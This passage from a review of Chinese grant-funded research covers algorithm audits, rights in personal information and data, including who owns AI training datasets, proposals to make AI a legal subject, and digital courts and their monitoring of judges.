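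This is much better evidence about algorithms than either conceptual paper provides. A grant of ordinary size can also support this kind of AI research, since the researchers need accounts and careful coding but no AI system of their own. Such audits have limits, however. Simulated users follow a plan, so they don't get bored, share videos with friends or change their minds as real users do. An outside auditor also has trouble telling how much of a change comes from the ranking formula and how much from the videos that news organisations choose to upload. Nor is a significant change necessarily bad, since a feed with more local news may be more useful to some people even if it gives less space to national events.

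Shi Wen and Chen Changfeng (2024) also discussed audits in *全球智能传播研究2023年热点议题*, a review of papers on AI and communication that leading Chinese and international journals published in 2023. They sorted the papers' topics into five areas: news organisations' relations with algorithms, algorithm audits, differences between humans and machines, algorithmic culture, and the language people use about algorithms. They found that audits were covering a wider range of systems with more complex designs. They also found many small experiments on how people respond to particular AI applications, and some doubts about whether the field's older theories still fit.

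The review credits a joint research fund of Tsinghua and Toyota as well as the major project, and Chen's 2021 article also credits a national talent programme, so the credits don't show how much of either work the major project paid for. Shi, who co-wrote both of the 2024 articles, works at Jinan University's journalism school, where Lin's project is based, but both articles credit the information-values project and not Lin's. Anyone sorting the publications by university could easily assign these two to the wrong grant.

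## What did the teams on data law, courts and social governance publish?

Lin Aijun and Chen Yixin wanted clearer ownership of personal data but did not explain what an owner could do with it. The fund seems to have paid two teams of lawyers to study that question. Peng Chengxin and Yang Siyi, who credit one of the two awards in their 2020 article, ask what rights people have in information about themselves and when a company can treat that information as its own property.

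Chinese courts had no settled approach to protecting personal data. Peng and Yang describe a case in which an airline passenger's friend booked his ticket and left only the friend's phone number, but a message about a cancelled flight reached the passenger's own phone. The court held that his name, number and itinerary together deserved protection as privacy, because big data had made such details easy to match. In another case, a man posted a court judgment on a neighbourhood noticeboard and online without removing the other party's details. The court found no breach of privacy, since the details were basic and already public, but found a breach of a right in personal information. In disputes between companies over users' data, courts usually protected the company that had collected it. They relied on unfair-competition law and avoided saying what right the company had.

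### Three tiers of rights

Peng and Yang propose to sort information into three tiers:

| Tier | What it covers | Kind of right | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Facts a person wants nobody to know, such as genetic data, some illnesses or sexual orientation | Purely personal | None |
| Personal information | Facts a person lets others know but not misuse | Mainly personal, partly economic | With consent |
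| Data | Processed information that no longer directly identifies anyone | Property of whoever processed it | Free to trade |

The same fact can move between tiers. For example, a phone number is normally personal information, but it may be private if its owner uses it only for family or has a confidential job. It becomes data once nobody can link it directly to a person.

A company would therefore need an internal body to assess information before using it. If an item might be private, the company could not use it commercially. The state could use private medical records to fight COVID-19, but only as the law provides. Everything else would need consent, and a court would settle disputes. Since people differ in what they consider private, Peng and Yang accept that the company will sometimes guess wrong.

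The boundary of the data tier is the weak point. De-identifying a record means removing or encoding the identifying details so that nobody can tell whom it concerns without extra information. Anonymising it makes identification permanently impossible. Peng and Yang accept that de-identified records are still personal information, yet they make de-identification the minimum condition for a company's property right, because technology can't guarantee anonymity and de-identification methods are fairly mature. This puts the same records in two tiers at once. They add that records return to the stricter tiers if someone identifies the people in them, but that may be too late for those people. They don't say who would have to track down the copies the company had already sold.

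Peng and Yang also criticize consent as it works now, because users either agree without a real choice or refuse and lose access to the service. They call for a new model of consent but leave its design to later work. They argue that companies should pay for the information they start from, though not necessarily to each user. A tax authority, fund or trust could collect the payment and spend it for users' benefit.

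### A platform that trains a model

Suppose a shopping platform wants to train a recommendation model on its users' names, addresses, purchases and searches for medicines. Under Peng and Yang's rule, it would have to leave out searches that might reveal a private illness. With users' consent, it could take the rest, replace names and addresses with codes, and own the resulting dataset. It could then train the model and sell the data. If it had consent but left the names and addresses in, it would have only a right to use the records.

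Cheng Xiao of Tsinghua University, whose 2020 article credits the parallel award, later took a different view of the economic value of personal data. Cheng Xiao (2024), in *论个人数据经济利益的归属与法律保护*, agrees that a person's "information" and "data" are the same thing in law. He argues that the right in personal information protects a person's economic interests as well as their dignity, so the law should not leave all the economic value to companies, but it does not need to create a separate ownership right either. People can realise the value through consent or a licence, which have different legal effects and suit different transactions. A 2023 major project funded this article, so it is evidence of how Cheng's thinking developed rather than of what the 2018 grant produced.

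On Cheng's view, a user who lets the platform process an order has presumably not licensed it to train a model for profit, so the user could ask for payment or refuse. Peng and Yang's collective payment would be easier to run, because one person's purchases add almost nothing to a model trained on millions of records, and a fair individual fee might be less than the cost of paying it. Cheng's approach gives more to someone who objects to the use itself, since a share in a public fund would not let that person opt out.

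Consent withdrawn after training is harder to handle, because deleting a user's record doesn't remove what the model has already learned from it. Peng and Yang give no rule for this case. They discuss AI mainly as a reason to share data, since richer data makes it develop faster.

### The case against individual control

Both answers start from the individual's right, which several Chinese lawyers thought was a mistake. Gao Fuping (2018), in *个人信息保护*, traces the idea of individual control to dignity in Europe and liberty in the United States. He objects that people need information about one another to deal with one another, so society has an interest in it too. He concludes that the law should move from individual to social control. Ding Xiaodong (2018), in *个人信息私法保护的困境与出路*, adds that foreign laws never gave people a right in personal information that they could enforce against everyone.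 He would rely on consumer law and public regulation of risk.

Peng and Yang partly accept this. They compare personal information to a beautiful private garden, whose owner can't stop passers-by from admiring it, and note that people have names and phone numbers so that others can use them. But the objection still applies to consent, because the platform's users can't inspect its training data or foresee how it will combine their records, while a regulator could. *数据权力视野下个人信息保护的趋向* (Wang Yuan, 2022) makes a similar point about power. It proposes restraining the companies that hold data and algorithms instead of giving individuals more rights that do little against them.

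Zhu Zhen (2022) defends individual rights in *捍卫权利模式*. He argues that some public interests support these rights, and that only a right gives a person a claim against someone who owes them a duty. But he thinks legislation should consist mainly of duties and prohibitions. This combination seems best for a platform, because regulators can check its practices as a whole while a user with a specific grievance can still sue.

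### What the legislature chose

Chinese law ended up combining private-law and public-law approaches to personal information. The Civil Code, adopted on 28 May 2020, has a chapter on privacy and personal information in its book on personality rights. Wang Qinghua (2022), in *个人信息权的体系化解释*, sees this as a victory for scholars who favoured private law. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 then gave people rights to know about and decide on the use of their information, and to inspect, copy, correct, delete and transfer it. Wang reads these as new rights under public law. Zhang Xiang (2022), in *个人信息权的宪法（学）证成*, notes that legislators added the words "according to the Constitution" to the 2021 law only in its third draft, without fully explaining why. He would base protection on the free development of personality, because control through notice and consent is becoming less effective.

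The legislature did not follow Peng and Yang on several details. They had criticised the draft code's category of "private information" because it overlapped with both privacy and personal information, but the final code kept it. They had also argued that "sensitive" personal information should not be a separate legal category, but the 2021 law made it one. That law allows companies to process medical information for a specific and necessary purpose if the person gives separate consent, whereas Peng and Yang would have barred commercial use of any medical fact that counted as private.

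The largest difference concerns the platform's dataset. Under the 2021 law, only anonymised information stops being personal information. Users would still have rights over the coded purchase records, so the company could not own them as fully as Peng and Yang's data tier suggests.

There is little reason to think their article influenced the code. They consulted one of their sources on 8 April 2020, seven weeks before the legislature adopted the code, and the provisions they discuss were already in the draft. Peng's author note lists his university posts and research fields but does not mention any part in drafting the code.

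Later rules deal with AI more directly. China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms require platforms to let users switch off personalised recommendations. The 2023 interim measures on generative AI require consent or another lawful basis for training on personal information. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, call for AI ethics norms and closer monitoring of risks. None of these rules settles who owns a training dataset. In 2024, Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues discussed proposals for a general AI law in *人工智能法*. The editors of the journal that published it reported that most scholars wanted faster legislation but disagreed on its aims, structure and specific rules.

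### Could an AI system be a legal subject?

A project outside the AI group led to a more speculative article. In *人工智能民事主体资格论*, Shi Guanbin (2019), a law professor at Hainan University, asks whether an AI system could be a subject in civil law, with rights and duties in its own name. Shi credits project 18ZDA143, which is on legislation to protect personality rights and mentions neither AI nor data in its title.

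Shi thinks the law could treat AI as a legal subject, as it already treats companies. He rejects the argument that this would degrade human beings or violate ethics. A machine has no money to pay for the harm it causes, so he proposes a compulsory insurance fund, modelled on a company's registered capital, to serve as the system's own assets. He believes this would help with accidents involving self-driving cars and with rights in works that AI creates.

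But he sees no urgency, because existing law can still handle these problems. He thinks the decision to grant the status should depend on whether it would serve human interests, and he wants scholars to prepare the theory in case legislators need it.

Opponents reply that robots aren't comparable to companies, because a company is a group of people whose decisions the law can attribute to it. They argue that a robot is more like an animal, since it has no such people behind it and can't understand what a duty is. They conclude that a human should always answer for what a robot does.

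The insurance fund also might not cover the full damage. A self-driving car might cause an injury costing 1 million yuan when its fund holds only 600,000. If the car alone is liable, as a company normally is for its own debts, the victim loses 400,000. If the manufacturer or owner must pay the rest, the car's legal status has added little, since compulsory insurance could provide the first 600,000 without it. Shi's case for further study still holds, but the case for giving AI legal status looks weak.

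The Civil Code recognises natural persons, legal persons and unincorporated organisations, but has no category for AI. The 2023 measures likewise place responsibility on the provider of a generative AI service. Debate over AI's legal status has nonetheless continued. *确立人工智能法律主体地位的再思考* (2024) proposes treating generative AI as a person with limited civil capacity, under rules borrowed from guardianship. This would identify a human guardian, but choosing between the developer, the operator and the user would raise the original question of liability again.

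### Courts and social governance

No known publication credits the awards on big-data legislation, judicial reform with modern technology or intelligent social governance. Scholars without those grants studied similar systems. Song Baozhen and Zhao Qiang (2024) write in *中国数字法学研究的奠基与深拓* that China's recent research on digital law first focused mainly on smart courts, then turned to personal information and platforms.

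"Smart court" has no precise definition. The China Story's *Smart Courts* treats these courts as the latest stage in two decades of automation, and compares technology to a "cheat code" for avoiding slow structural reform of the judiciary. Jia Yu (2024), in *论数字法院*, gives a more favourable account of what he calls "digital courts". As president of Shanghai's High People's Court, Jia helps to run the policy he describes.

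In Jia's account, developers break court data down into usable elements, build a model for a particular task and embed it in the court's working system. The models check the quality of cases continuously and warn of risks. They also support services for litigants and help courts take part in social governance. A model might, for example, detect that a lender has filed two claims for the same debt. Jia's conditions are that judges remain the decision-makers, judicial data is secure and the models are reliable.

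Fan Chuanming, in *被敞视的法官*, examines how such systems affect judges. Supervisors used to check cases mainly before or after the event, but they can now follow each stage as it happens, and the system records what the judge does. Fan compares the result to a panopticon, a prison where inmates can always be watched. He accepts that monitoring encourages judges to follow the rules, but he worries that procedures, standards of judgment and staff appraisals all push them towards rulings that look uniform even when cases differ in substance. He wants reform to refocus on the judge's duty to decide the case.

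Jia's first condition doesn't fully meet this concern. A judge can keep every formal power and still change a ruling to avoid a warning that a supervisor will see. Some uniformity is desirable, though, because similar cases should get similar results. To see which effect is larger, researchers could compare how often judges depart from the usual outcome before and after a court introduces the system, and how many of those departures survive appeal.

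Pei Wei (2018), in *个人信息大数据与刑事正当程序的冲突及其调和*, found that big data was expanding duties to collect, keep and share information about members of the public for criminal cases. It was also leading officials to act earlier, when there may be only a predicted risk. Pei saw a conflict with the presumption of innocence and with equality between prosecution and defence, and proposed changes to procedural rules to restore the balance. For example, if software marks someone as a likely offender, the police may act before any crime, and a defence lawyer may be unable to examine the data or the method behind the prediction.

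Under the Personal Information Protection Law, people can ask for an explanation of an automated decision that seriously affects them, and can refuse the decision if it was made by automated means alone. The law also covers state bodies, but they don't have to notify people when doing so would hinder their official duties. Someone who doesn't know that the police have classed them as a risk is unlikely to ask for an explanation.
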